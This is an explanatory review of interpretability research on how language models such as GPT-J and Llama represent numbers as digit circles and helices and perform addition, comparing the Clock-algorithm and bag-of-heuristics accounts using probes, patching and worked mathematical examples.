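Fine-tuning does not seem to create the pattern. GPT-J and Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, had spikes at similar periods in their late layers when the team gave them four worked examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning them. 93% of GPT-J's wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10, as were all the wrong answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose internal activations the team could not inspect.

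### Circles for single digits

In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2025) started by giving Llama 3-8B 5,000 additions of seven numbers, and most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. When it added four to eight numbers, about 80% of its errors affected only one digit of the answer, often not the last one. If the correct answer were 833, for example, a wrong answer of 633 or 823 would be more typical than 831 or 834. If the model stored numbers as points on a line and made small errors in position, its answers should be off by small amounts instead.

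Comparisons gave a similar result. When asked for the larger of two numbers that differed in one digit, the model was right 94% of the time if they differed in the units digit and 92% if they differed in the hundreds digit. A model that compared sizes should detect a difference of several hundred more reliably than a difference of one or two.

These errors suggest that the model handles digits separately, so the researchers trained a probe for each digit. Each probe projects the activation onto two directions and reads the digit from the angle. For the units digit, the target is the Fourier feature of period 10. For the tens digit, the target angle changes only when that digit does, so all numbers from 10 to 19 belong at 36° and all from 20 to 29 at 72°. The researchers trained the probes on 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on the remaining 200.

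In Llama 3-8B, the probes recovered every digit of 91% of the test numbers, averaged over all but the earliest layers, even though the model receives a number such as 375 as a single token. The figure for Mistral 7B, which receives numbers digit by digit, was 92%. A probe that placed all 2,000 numbers on one circle failed almost completely, but this is weak evidence because neighbours on that circle are only 0.18° apart. Probing for the numbers' digits in another base is a better control. Bases 9 and 11 require about the same precision as base 10, yet the probes got at most 12% of numbers right in either. Apart from base 10, only base 5 exceeded 16%, at 67% for Llama and 72% for Mistral.

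The probes also worked to some extent on number words, which were not in their training data. In the best layer, they correctly decoded 69% of the words from "zero" to "fifty". So part of the digit representation seems to encode the number itself rather than how it is written.

The errors are weaker evidence for circles than the probes are. They count against a single noisy number line, but they don't favour rotation over a bag of heuristics, which would also give 823 instead of 833 if its rule for the tens digit were faulty.

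### Why a spike is not enough

*Convergent Evolution*, a later paper by the four GPT-2-XL researchers and Mikhail Belkin, found that spikes are much easier to produce than they had seemed. It reports spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained model examined, from GPT-2 to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3. Word embeddings that predate large language models also have them, as does a plain count of how often each number appears in the training text. People write round numbers more often than nearby numbers, so the counts rise and fall at regular intervals.

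A count of how often people write 17 does not reveal that 17 ends in 7. To test whether embeddings do, the researchers trained linear probes to predict the remainder of $n$ after division by $T$ (written $n$ mod $T$). They scored the probes on a scale from 0 for guessing to 100 for perfect:

$$\kappa = 100 \times \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/T}{1 - 1/T}$$

They trained several models of roughly 300 million parameters or fewer on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. The transformer, the architecture behind GPT and Llama, scored 96 for remainders mod 2 and 85 for remainders mod 10. The mod 10 score corresponds to getting 87% of last digits correct. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, had more power at period 10 than the transformer but scored about 0. The raw counts also scored about 0.

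A theorem in the paper explains how this can happen. Sort the numbers into groups by their remainder mod $T$, where $T$ divides $N$. Let $\mu_r$ be the average embedding of the group with remainder $r$, and $\mu$ the average over all numbers. Then

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{r=0}^{T-1}\lVert \mu_r-\mu\rVert^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\ell=1}^{T-1}\lVert F_{\ell/T}\rVert^2$$

The right-hand side is the power at period $T$ and at the shorter periods that make up the same pattern. If it is zero, all groups have the same average, and a probe that relies on differences between averages does no better than chance. Periodic power is therefore necessary, but it is not sufficient, because the equation leaves out how widely the members of each group scatter around their average. The second part of the theorem is that, for any amount of power, there are embeddings from which no linear classifier can predict remainders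 more than marginally better than chance.

The proof uses embeddings with a single dimension:

$$e(n) = A\,(n \bmod T) + B\,\lfloor n/T \rfloor$$

With $T = 10$, $A = 5$ and $B = 0.03$, all the numbers from 0 to 999 that end in 7 lie between 35 and 38, and all those that end in 8 lie between 40 and 43, so the last digit is easy to read. If $B$ is 31 instead, then 20, 17, 21 and 18 lie at 62, 66, 67 and 71, and the last digits are mixed together along the whole line. The best linear classifier then gets about 11% of last digits right, compared with 10% for guessing. But the power at period 10 is the same in both cases, because the distances between the average positions of numbers with each last digit depend only on $A$.

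In embeddings with many dimensions, a probe can look for the direction $v$ in which the groups are furthest apart relative to their internal scatter:

$$\max_{v}\ \frac{v^\top S_B\, v}{v^\top S_W\, v}$$

$S_B$ is the covariance of the group averages, and $S_W$ is the average covariance within the groups. At period 10, the ratio of $S_B$ to $S_W$ was about a hundred times smaller in the LSTM than in the transformer. With a residual stream like a transformer's, the LSTM's score for last digits rose from about 0 to 39.

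In large pretrained models, the last digit (the remainder mod 10) can be read almost perfectly, but the readability of other remainders varies more. In Llama 3-8B, remainders mod 3 can be read nearly perfectly from the embeddings, while remainders mod 7 can be read no better than guessing. A neuron in that model with a rule about division by 3 could therefore use the operands' remainders directly from the embeddings, but one with a rule about division by 7 would need more computation first.

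### What the text contributes

To find out which properties of text make the last digit readable, the researchers retrained the transformer while removing one type of information at a time. The spikes stayed almost the same throughout, but the scores for last digits did not:

| Change during training | Score mod 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers visible to one another | 77.2 |
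| Context of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most two numbers visible to one another | 53.0 |
| No number visible to any other | 45.0 |
| Context of two tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers replaced with a sequence from other documents | 28.8 |
| Each number replaced at random, according to overall frequency | About 0 |

The last row shows that overall frequency is enough to produce spikes but not readable digits, which require numbers in context. The surrounding words and other nearby numbers both contribute, since the score falls when either is missing.

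*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) helps explain mathematically why context should produce circles in particular. Suppose a set of words forms a cycle, like the months, and how often two of them occur together depends only on the distance between them around the cycle. The main directions of variation in embeddings learned from these statistics are then sine and cosine waves. They come in equally strong pairs, and each pair forms a circle. The same reasoning would give a circle of period 10 if numbers that share a last digit tend to appear in similar contexts, as 99 and 199 do in prices.

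Readable digits may also help a model learn arithmetic later. The transformer trained on unchanged text learned six-digit and nine-digit addition faster than the one trained on text with randomly replaced numbers. But random replacement removes all the information about numbers in the text, including their approximate size, so the advantage might not come from the digits.

### Models that see only sums

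A model can also acquire these features from arithmetic alone, provided that its tokens require it. The researchers trained transformers from random weights on nothing but additions, with tokens of up to three digits. For longer numbers, the model has to produce the answer in blocks, and each block obeys

$$c_i = (a_i + b_i + \gamma_i) \bmod 1000$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the corresponding blocks of the operands and $\gamma_i$ is a carry of 0 or 1. With operands of up to nine digits, the embeddings developed clear spikes, and the scores for remainders mod 2, 5 and 10 were nearly perfect.

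When sums stay below 1,000, every answer fits into one token and none wraps around. In this setting, the embeddings differed from run to run, and none had readable remainders. Only one of the two runs that used AdamW, a common optimizer, learned to solve sums it had not seen. Tests on sums of six-digit numbers confirmed that tokenization caused the features, which appeared when the tokenizer split these numbers into blocks of three digits but not when most of the numbers were single tokens. This fits the earlier experiment in which GPT-2-XL, trained from random weights on single-token sums, developed no spikes.

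The periods depend on the number base. Probes could read remainders mod 2, 5 and 10 from models trained on addition in base 10, and remainders mod 3, 5 and 15 from models trained in base 15. In base 16, the spikes fell at arbitrary frequencies and the probes did no better than chance. The proposed explanation is the Chinese remainder theorem. In base 10, a number's last digit is determined by its remainders mod 2 and mod 5. For example, 7 is the only digit that is odd and leaves 2 when divided by 5. The last digit in base 16 can't be split into independent remainders this way because 16 is a power of 2.

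This is a plausible account of why some bases are easier to learn, but it relies on evidence from only three bases. Periodic addition would also still be possible in base 16, since a single circle of period 16 would be enough.

### Testing whether a model uses its circles

A model may not use information in its answer even when a probe can read it from the activations. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) trained circular probes on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, using a set of three-digit additions, half of which the model got wrong. In the last layers, one probe read the first digit the model was about to write and another read the first digit of the correct answer, each with more than 90% accuracy. So the activations often contained the correct digit while the model wrote a different one. Sun and colleagues think the second probe probably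 refines partial, noisy information that the model fails to decode fully.

A model may also add well without an obvious periodic pattern in its embeddings. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) used a probe based on sine waves to identify almost every number from its embedding in most of the models they studied. The exception was OLMo 2 32B, an open model that got only 0.05% of additions wrong even though its embeddings hardly showed the waves. Its later layers may build periodic features that its embeddings lack, or it may add in some other way.

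The most important evidence therefore comes from changing the features and observing the answer, as Zhou and colleagues did with their filters. Kadlčík and colleagues instead tried to repair the features. Their probe incorrectly decoded four numbers (0, 4, 977 and 999) in a Llama 3 model with one billion parameters. They adjusted the four embeddings to fit the pattern of the others, and the error rate on additions involving these numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. The effect is modest and involves very few numbers, but it is in the expected direction.

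In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) intervened in later layers when a model was about to get a multiplication wrong. They moved its activations towards a vector that their sine-wave probe decoded as the correct product, which corrected 30% of the errors in the best case. This shows that later layers can use a number in this form, but because the researchers had to supply the correct product, it does not show that errors in the wave representation caused the original mistakes.

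Levy and Geva tested the digit circles of Llama 3-8B with prompts such as "375+0=". In layer 3, they reversed the part of the activation along the two directions for one digit. This moves the digit to the opposite side of its circle and should change it by 5. For example, changing the 7 in 375 should give 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 15% of cases for the units and hundreds digits and 10% for the tens. About half of the answers were at least close. A similar intervention on a linear representation of the number's size succeeded less than 1% of the time.

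The digit circles therefore affect the answer, though in most cases the edit did not produce exactly the intended answer. Levy and Geva suggest that the model may hold other representations of the same number, or that some information had already moved on before layer 3. They also had to multiply the reversed component by 19 to get these results, which may have pushed the activations well outside their normal range. Because every prompt added zero, the experiment tests how the model reads one number from its circles, not whether it adds two numbers by combining their angles.

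## The case for the Clock algorithm

Researchers call addition by angles the Clock algorithm because it resembles moving the hour hand of a clock forward five hours, from 9 to 2. They first described it in tiny networks that had learned only one kind of addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark then argued that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B, which learned from ordinary text, add in much the same way.

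### Addition by rotation in a small network

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons to add modulo 113. The answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 70 + 60 gives 17. The network quickly memorised the 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs it was trained on, but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%.

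The team examined the weights and activations of the finished network and concluded that it adds in four steps:

1. The embedding turns the number $a$ into the coordinates $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$ for several angles $w$, and does the same for $b$.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these coordinates into $\cos(w(a+b))$ and $\sin(w(a+b))$.
3. For every possible answer $c$, the output weights compute $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is correct.
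4. The network adds these values over all the angles $w$ to get the logit of $c$.

The second step is the actual addition. The network stores coordinates, not angles, so it can't simply add two angles together. It needs the trigonometric identities

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y$$

$$\sin(x+y) = \sin x\cos y + \cos x\sin y$$

The third step uses a similar identity:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

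This step is easier for the network, because $\cos(wc)$ and $\sin(wc)$ are constants for each answer and the output weights can contain them.

The network uses five angles, which are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times 360°/113. On the first circle, each number is about 44.6° further round than the one before. This puts 70 at 242.1° and 60 at 156.1°. The angles add up to 398.2°, or 38.2° after a complete turn, which is the position of 17. In coordinates, 70 is at (−0.468, −0.884) and 60 is at (−0.914, 0.405). The identities give

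$$\cos(x+y) = (-0.468)(-0.914) - (-0.884)(0.405) \approx 0.79$$

$$\sin(x+y) = (-0.884)(-0.914) + (-0.468)(0.405) \approx 0.62$$

and (0.79, 0.62) is the point at 38.2°.

One circle is not enough to pick out 17. Eight steps around this circle are almost a complete turn, so 9 and 25 each score 0.998 in the third step, against 1 for 17. Both score −0.990 on the second circle. The numbers 1 and 33 score above 0.96 on both of these circles but well below zero on the circle for 52. 17 has a clear lead only after the network adds the waves together.

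Several findings support this description. Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five angles, account for almost all of the connection between the neurons and the logits. A wave in $a+b$ explains at least 93% of the variance in the activations along each direction. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits made the network clearly worse, while removing every other frequency improved it. The mechanism formed gradually, while accuracy on unseen pairs was still low. Accuracy jumped later, as a training penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers.

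These results are strong evidence about the input and output coordinates of the addition, but how the network gets from one to the other is less clear. The identities require products such as $\cos x\cos y$, whereas a neuron in a plain MLP takes a weighted sum of its inputs. Nanda and colleagues found two attention heads that supply some of the products, because the weight each head gives to an operand is a wave that multiplies another wave. *Neel's Modular Arithmetic Model*, a set of research notes on the paper, questions whether this shows that the network uses the identities.

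Later work found another form in the MLP. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, studied networks that add modulo 59. They included one that earlier researchers had classed as using the Clock and one classed as using a rival method, the Pizza algorithm. In both, the pre-activations of neurons in the first MLP were close to

$$\cos(wa+\phi) + \cos(wb+\psi)$$

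where $\phi$ and $\psi$ are constants. This is a wave in one operand plus a wave in the other, without any product. The team concluded that networks do not in practice form the Clock's sum of angles at this point. Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, found the same form in a two-layer transformer whose addition circuit, run on its own, gets 99.94% of sums right.

The products can still arise when the neuron applies its nonlinear function. If that function were squaring, the result would contain $2\cos x\cos y$, which supplies the product in the first identity. Real networks use other functions, but any nonlinear function mixes the two waves to some extent. The final logits can therefore follow the Clock formula even if no component carries out the identities term by term.

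### A helix for every number

Circles suit addition modulo 113 because the answers wrap around. Ordinary sums don't wrap around, and language models also use numbers for many other tasks. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore had to find out how their three models represent numbers before studying how the models add them.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1-8B 98.0%. GPT-J and Pythia did much worse in the experiments by Nikankin and colleagues, where the operands went up to 300. Kantamneni and Tegmark also used different prompts, which told GPT-J and Pythia to output only a number. They report that adding instructions improved the results considerably.

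In GPT-J's residual stream after the first layer, the team found the familiar spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. The spike at period 2 disappeared when they analysed 361 numbers instead of 360, so they treated this analysis as preliminary. They also found a nearly linear relationship between a number's size and its vector's position along the direction in which the vectors for 0 to 99 vary most. When larger numbers are included, this relationship breaks sharply at 100, which suggests that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently.

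A line and a circle together make a helix, like a spiral staircase that rises as it turns. Kantamneni and Tegmark combined one line with several circles and modelled the vector for the number $a$ as

$$\text{helix}(a) = C\,B(a)^\top$$

$$B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]$$

with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. They chose 100 partly because its wave was strong and partly because people write numbers in base 10. For 17, the nine entries of $B$ are 17 itself and its two coordinates on each of the four circles. The matrix $C$ assigns each entry a direction in the residual stream, which has 4,096 dimensions in GPT-J.

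To find $C$ for each layer, they collected the vectors at the first operand's position and reduced them to 100 dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Then they used linear regression to find the matrix that best predicts the reduced vectors from $B(a)$, and converted the result back to the original number of dimensions.

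A good fit would not show that the model uses the helix, so they tested it with activation patching. They inserted the fitted helix for $a$ into a run with a different first operand, $a'+b$, and measured the rise in the logit of $a+b$. For comparison, they also inserted the real vector and three other approximations. The average increases, each in its best layer, were as follows:

| Vector inserted | Increase in the logit of $a+b$ |
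|---|---|
| Real activation | 8.34 |
| Helix: one line and four circles | 7.21 |
| Four circles without the line | 6.83 |
| First nine principal components | 6.13 |
| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix had 86% of the effect of the real vector. The polynomial, also built from nine functions of $a$, had only 37%, so the result depends on the waves and not just on the number of terms. The circles without the line did nearly as well as the helix, which suggests that the line contributes little to addition. The principal components capture as much variation as nine directions can, but they also did worse than the helix, so the variation that matters for addition is evidently not always the largest.

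The team also checked whether the helix was flexible enough to fit anything. When they shuffled the numbers before fitting, so that the helix had to run through them in random order, inserting the fitted helix no longer had a meaningful effect. A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers still beat the principal components on the other 20%. They also fitted the circle of period 100 without the numbers that end in 3, then looked at where those numbers fell. The number 93, for instance, landed between 89 and 95.

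Finally, removing the helix's directions from the residual stream damaged GPT-J's addition about as much as removing the whole vector did. So for two-digit addition, the helix carries most of the information that GPT-J uses about an operand. The helix accounts less well for some other tasks.

### How GPT-J gets from two operands to an answer

If GPT-J adds on these circles, a sum such as 36 + 47 becomes four smaller additions:

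| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 47 | Angle of the sum | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd numbers |
| 5 | 72° | 144° | 216° | Numbers that end in 3 or 8 |
| 10 | 216° | 252° | 108° | Numbers that end in 3 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 169.2° | 298.8° | 83 and 183 |

The answers range from 0 to 198, so the angles on the circle of period 100 leave two candidates. Either the line or a wave of period 200 can separate them. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a wave of this period in the output of many of the neurons that write the answer.

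Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J, which has 28 layers numbered 0 to 27, adds two numbers in stages. It first represents each operand as a helix at that operand's position. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then turn them into a helix for the sum, written helix($a+b$), and the MLPs in layers 19 to 27 convert this helix into logits.

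To separate these roles, the team used path patching, a form of activation patching that restricts a change to chosen routes. Changing an attention head's output and letting the change reach only the logits measures the head's direct effect. The rest of its total effect is indirect and passes through later components. The output of a head that supplies operands should have a mostly indirect effect and be replaceable by helices for $a$ and $b$, while the output of a head that sends the answer to the logits should have a mostly direct effect and be replaceable by helix($a+b$).

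Of the 20 attention heads that matter most, 11 fit the first description and five fit the second. The other four, in layers 15 to 18, carry both the operands and the sum. The researchers restricted the heads to these roles by replacing their outputs with the corresponding helices and allowing the answer heads to affect only the logits. The 20 heads kept almost 80% of their combined effect. They still kept about 70% when no head was allowed a mixed role.

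The MLPs divide in a similar way. From layer 14 to layer 18, helix($a+b$) becomes an increasingly good substitute for their outputs, and most of their effect is indirect. From layer 19 onwards, it works less well, and more of their effect goes straight to the logits. At some layers, helix($a+b$), with only nine parameters, also reproduces the effect of the whole residual stream at the last position better than 27 principal components do. This is good evidence that GPT-J represents the sum in the same format as the operands before it writes the answer.

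### What the neurons read

The team next used gradients to estimate each MLP neuron's effect, because patching the neurons one at a time would have taken too long. They kept the top 4,587, about 1% of the total. With the remaining neurons set to their average activations, GPT-J still completed 80% of the prompts correctly.

They plotted the pre-activations of these neurons for all pairs of operands and found repeating stripes, most often with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. They modelled the pre-activation of neuron $n$ in layer $l$ as

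$$N_n^l(a,b) = \sum_{t} c_t\,t + \sum_{T}\sum_{t} c_{Tt}\cos\left(\frac{2\pi}{T}(t-d_{Tt})\right)$$

where $t$ stands for $a$, $b$ and $a+b$ in turn, and $T$ for the four periods. Each $c$ sets the strength of a term, and each $d$ sets the number at which a wave peaks. The formula has 27 adjustable constants per neuron, which the team fitted to the neuron's values on the sums.

They tested the formula by replacing the neurons' real pre-activations with the fitted ones and again setting all other neurons to their averages. The model kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with the real values. Nikankin and colleagues did not run the corresponding test with their labels, so the evidence for the Fourier description is more direct on this point.

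The test checks what the neurons respond to, but not whether they can produce the sum together. The formula includes waves in $a+b$, so a later neuron receives a value based on the correct sum even if the earlier neurons have failed to compute it.

The constants do help to locate the addition. In MLPs 14 to 18, the neurons' fits rely mainly on waves in the separate operands, while from layer 19 onwards they rely mainly on waves in $a+b$. A pre-activation depends only on what is already in the residual stream, so it can contain a wave in $a+b$ only after an earlier component has combined the operands. The results for whole MLPs also suggest that layers 14 to 18 do most of the combining.

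### Why GPT-J is often wrong by ten

GPT-J gets 19.5% of the sums wrong. In more than half of these cases its output is a wrong number, and in the rest it is not a number at all. Of the wrong numbers, 45.7% are 10 too low and 27.9% are 10 too high. Other models make similar mistakes. Zhou and colleagues found that 73% of Phi-2's wrong answers and 87% of those from Google's PaLM-2 were off by a multiple of 10.

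Forgotten carries are unlikely to be the main reason GPT-J gives answers that are 10 too low. A person who forgets to carry the 1 in 36 + 47 gets 73. If GPT-J made the same mistake, these errors should come mainly from sums in which the units digits add up to 10 or more. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that such sums were not significantly more common among these errors than among the others, though a statistical test of this kind can miss a small effect. They rejected the carry hypothesis and concluded that GPT-J has trouble reading the answer from the helix.

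The circles may explain why an answer can be off by exactly 10. The numbers 73, 83 and 93 share a position on the circles of period 2, 5 and 10, so they differ only on the line and on the circle of period 100, where each is 36° from the next. The neurons with the greatest direct effect tend to raise and lower the logits of numbers in a repeating pattern, often with the same period as the wave they read. The most common period in the final logits is 10, so when 83 is the right answer, 73 and 93 also get high logits. The logits also tend to fall as numbers get larger, which gives 73 an advantage over 93 and would explain why answers are more often too low than too high.

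This account fits the errors well, but a bag of heuristics with weak rules for the tens digit would produce the same mistakes.

Carrying can cause errors when a model writes long answers one digit at a time. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, adds three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the leftmost digit first, so it has to work out each carry in advance. According to them, it estimates the contribution from the columns on the right as a continuous quantity, such as 1.51, and then effectively rounds down to get a carry of 1. If the true value is just below 2, a little noise can push the estimate past 2 and make the digit too large by 1. GPT-J avoids this problem because it writes a two-digit answer as a single token.

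### Why a model might prefer circles to a line

Addition is simpler on a line than on a circle. If each number had a precise position on a line, a model could add two positions and look up the result. Kantamneni and Tegmark conjecture that GPT-J uses circles because it does not place numbers on a line precisely enough.

They tested this by fitting a straight line to GPT-J's vectors for the numbers from 0 to 99. The fit was close, with an $R^2$ of 0.997 (1 would be perfect). They then did addition by adding the numbers' points on the line and choosing the number nearest to the result. For answers up to 100, this gave the correct sum less than 20% of the time, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself. They compare the line to a slide rule, on which a small error in position changes the answer, and the circles to decimal digits.

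The experiment is preliminary. It shows that the line in GPT-J would be a poor way to add, but it doesn't rule out that training could have produced a better line. It also shows an advantage of circles, but not that the model uses them to add.

Imprecision would also explain why a model uses short periods as well as long ones. In Llama 3.1-8B, Feucht and colleagues found two neurons in layer 18 that respond to whether the sum is odd or even. Setting only these two to zero moved some of the probability from the right answer to neighbouring numbers, as we would expect if the short periods sharpen an approximate answer.

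### The missing step

Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step in which MLPs 14 to 18 turn helix($a$) and helix($b$) into helix($a+b$). They suspect the model uses trigonometric identities but did not find neurons that compute the required products. This is a serious gap, because the identities are what would make the procedure a rotation.

The helix for the sum is weaker evidence than "Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" suggests when it calls the helix compelling evidence that all three models use the Clock algorithm. GPT-J represents the number 83 as a helix when 83 appears in the prompt, so it may well do the same whenever it has arrived at 83 as an answer. A model that looked up 36 + 47 in a table could write the same helix. Layers 14 to 18 offer more specific support for the Clock algorithm, because their neurons read periodic features of the operands and their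 MLPs write periodic features of the sum. However, several methods could compute the sum's features from the operands' features.

Feucht and colleagues came closer to observing this step in Llama 3.1-8B. They used distributed alignment search, which takes a chosen quantity, such as an operand or the answer, and learns a small set of directions such that swapping activations along them between two prompts also swaps that quantity. Swapping the operands worked just before the MLP in layer 18 but much less well just after it, where swapping the answer worked almost every time. The model therefore seems to do most of the addition in this MLP.

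Most of that computation happens in the 28 neurons whose removal cut Llama's accuracy on addition to 24%. With the rest of that MLP set to zero, Llama still got 86% of sums right, compared with 95% normally. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to the circle of its own period. For example, when the model works out the time four hours after 18:00, each group's vectors add up to one that points to the position of 22 on that group's circle, so no single neuron has to produce the correct angle.

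Together, the 28 neurons therefore do what the Clock algorithm requires, but the researchers did not derive the result from the trigonometric identities. On questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 multiply a reading of one operand by a reading of the other, which is a natural way to form a product such as $\cos x\cos y$. On plain sums, however, all 28 respond to both operands in both readings. The operands may already be partly combined when they reach layer 18, which would make the calculation harder to separate into products.

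### The weaker fit in Llama and Gemma

Kantamneni and Tegmark got weaker results for Llama 3.1-8B than for the other two models. Inserting a helix for an operand worked well in Llama, but helix($a+b$) was a considerably worse substitute for the residual stream at the last position. They suspected that Llama's gated MLPs allow other methods of addition, but did not investigate further. In a post accompanying the paper, Subhash Kantamneni wrote that language models probably use several coupled algorithms.

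Later experiments provide better evidence that Llama uses its circles. Feucht and colleagues changed the Fourier features in layer 18 to encode a different sum, and the model's answer usually changed to the new number. But they had to make the features ten times larger than normal, and they suggest that the features alone may not fully override the rest of the calculation. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary by Goodfire, where the research took place, describes the evidence as compelling but incomplete for this reason.

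Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, compared Llama 3.1-8B with Gemma 4 12B, a newer Google model. They used distributed alignment search to find the directions that control the answer, then kept only the 11 closest to Fourier features. These had 84% of the full set's effect in Llama but only 23% in Gemma, even though exchanging the activations along all 22 directions in Gemma changed the answer as intended in 69% to 86% of cases, depending on the task.

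The Clock account may therefore not extend to Gemma, but the comparison is inconclusive. The team examined layer 43 of 48 in Gemma, close to the output, and in GPT-J the helix also fits less well in the later layers. Gemma also writes numbers one digit at a time, so at the point the team examined, it was about to write only the first digit of the answer, while Llama writes the whole number at once.

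## How one neuron can fit both descriptions

Nikankin and colleagues' rules and Kantamneni and Tegmark's waves both describe when an MLP neuron responds. The teams may have found different kinds of neuron, or they may have described the same kind in different words. Their results are hard to compare directly, because they made different choices at almost every step:

| | Nikankin and colleagues | Kantamneni and Tegmark |
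|---|---|---|
| Main model | Llama 3-8B, with gated MLPs | GPT-J, with plain MLPs |
| Task | Four operations, operands 0 to 300 | Mainly addition, operands 0 to 99 |
| Prompt | The bare expression | "Output ONLY a number." before the sum |
| Neurons examined | 3,200 per operation, ranked by patching | 4,587, ranked by gradients |
| Quantity described | Activation, multiplied by the correct answer's logit for rules about the result | Pre-activation |
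| Description | Categories designed by hand | A formula with 27 fitted constants |
| Measure of fit | Overlap between a rule and the neuron's highest-scoring pairs | Squared error over the sums |

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025), a study of how language models add, sorts earlier work into two opposing camps, with the Clock algorithm in one and the bag of heuristics in the other. The two teams describe the disagreement more mildly. Nikankin and colleagues, referring to the earlier work on GPT-2-XL, call the use of Fourier features "only a partial view". They argue that models also use many other features, as well as "heuristics relying on these features". Their account therefore already allows for heuristics built from Fourier features.

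Kantamneni and Tegmark note that the top neurons in Llama 3-8B have "activation patterns unlike those we identified in GPT-J", which strengthens their suspicion that Llama uses a modified algorithm. They may be right, but they compared Llama's activations with GPT-J's pre-activations, and the same neuron can have smooth stripes before the nonlinear function and sharp bands after it.

GPT-J is a better comparison, because both teams studied it and had some success with their own descriptions. Nikankin and colleagues took its important neurons from layer 17 onwards, and almost 75% of Kantamneni and Tegmark's top neurons are in 11 MLPs between layers 14 and 27. The two sets therefore probably overlap a good deal, although neither paper compares them neuron by neuron.

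### From rules to waves

Whether one neuron could fit both descriptions is partly a question of mathematics, which needs no experiment. A rule about remainders is exactly equal to a sum of waves:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\cos\frac{2\pi k(n-r)}{T} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } n \text{ leaves remainder } r \text{ when divided by } T\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If $n$ leaves the remainder $r$, every cosine is 1 and the sum is $T$. Otherwise the cosines cancel and the sum is 0. The term for $k=0$ is a constant, and the others are waves with periods $T$, $T/2$, $T/3$ and so on. The rule "the result is odd" needs only one wave, of period 2. The rule "the result leaves 3 when divided by 5" needs two equally strong waves, with periods 5 and 2.5.

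This doesn't yet favour the Fourier account, since enough waves can reproduce any pattern over a finite set of numbers. The account makes the stronger claim that a few waves with particular periods are enough. One way to see how much this demands is to calculate how much of each rule's variation Kantamneni and Tegmark's four periods can capture. For sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, the shares are:

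| Rule about the result | Share captured by periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 |
|---|---|
| It is odd | 100% |
| It ends in 8 | 56% |
| It leaves 3 when divided by 5 | 50% |
| It is divisible by 8 | About 14% |
| It ends in 64 | 7% |
| It is divisible by 3 | Almost none |

The rule "ends in 64" repeats every 100 numbers, so its longest wave has period 100. That wave alone describes the rule poorly, because the rule matches only one number in each hundred, and reproducing such a narrow spike takes all 50 waves that fit into that period, in nearly equal amounts.

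Range rules consist mostly of long waves. If results can go from 0 to 300, waves with periods of 50 or more account for about 85% of the variation in the rule "the result is between 150 and 180". Waves with periods of 10.4 or less, which Zhou and colleagues counted as high frequencies, account for only about 4%. Their observation that the MLPs in GPT-2-XL approximate the answer with low frequencies is therefore close to the claim that those MLPs apply range rules.

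### From waves to rules

The percentages in the table are for rules that switch sharply between on and off. A neuron does not need to receive such a sharp signal, because its nonlinear function can create one. Suppose that a neuron's pre-activation is

$$10\cos\frac{2\pi(s-8)}{10} - 9$$

where $s$ is the result. This equals 1 if $s$ ends in 8, about −0.9 if it ends in 7 or 9, and less for every other digit. A function that replaces negative values with zero, called a ReLU, then leaves an activation of 1 for results that end in 8 and 0 for all others. The neuron reads a single smooth wave and applies an exact rule. If the constant were −5 instead of −9, the neuron would also fire, less strongly, for results that end in 7 or 9. GPT-J uses a smoother function than ReLU, which would blur the edges of the rule a little.

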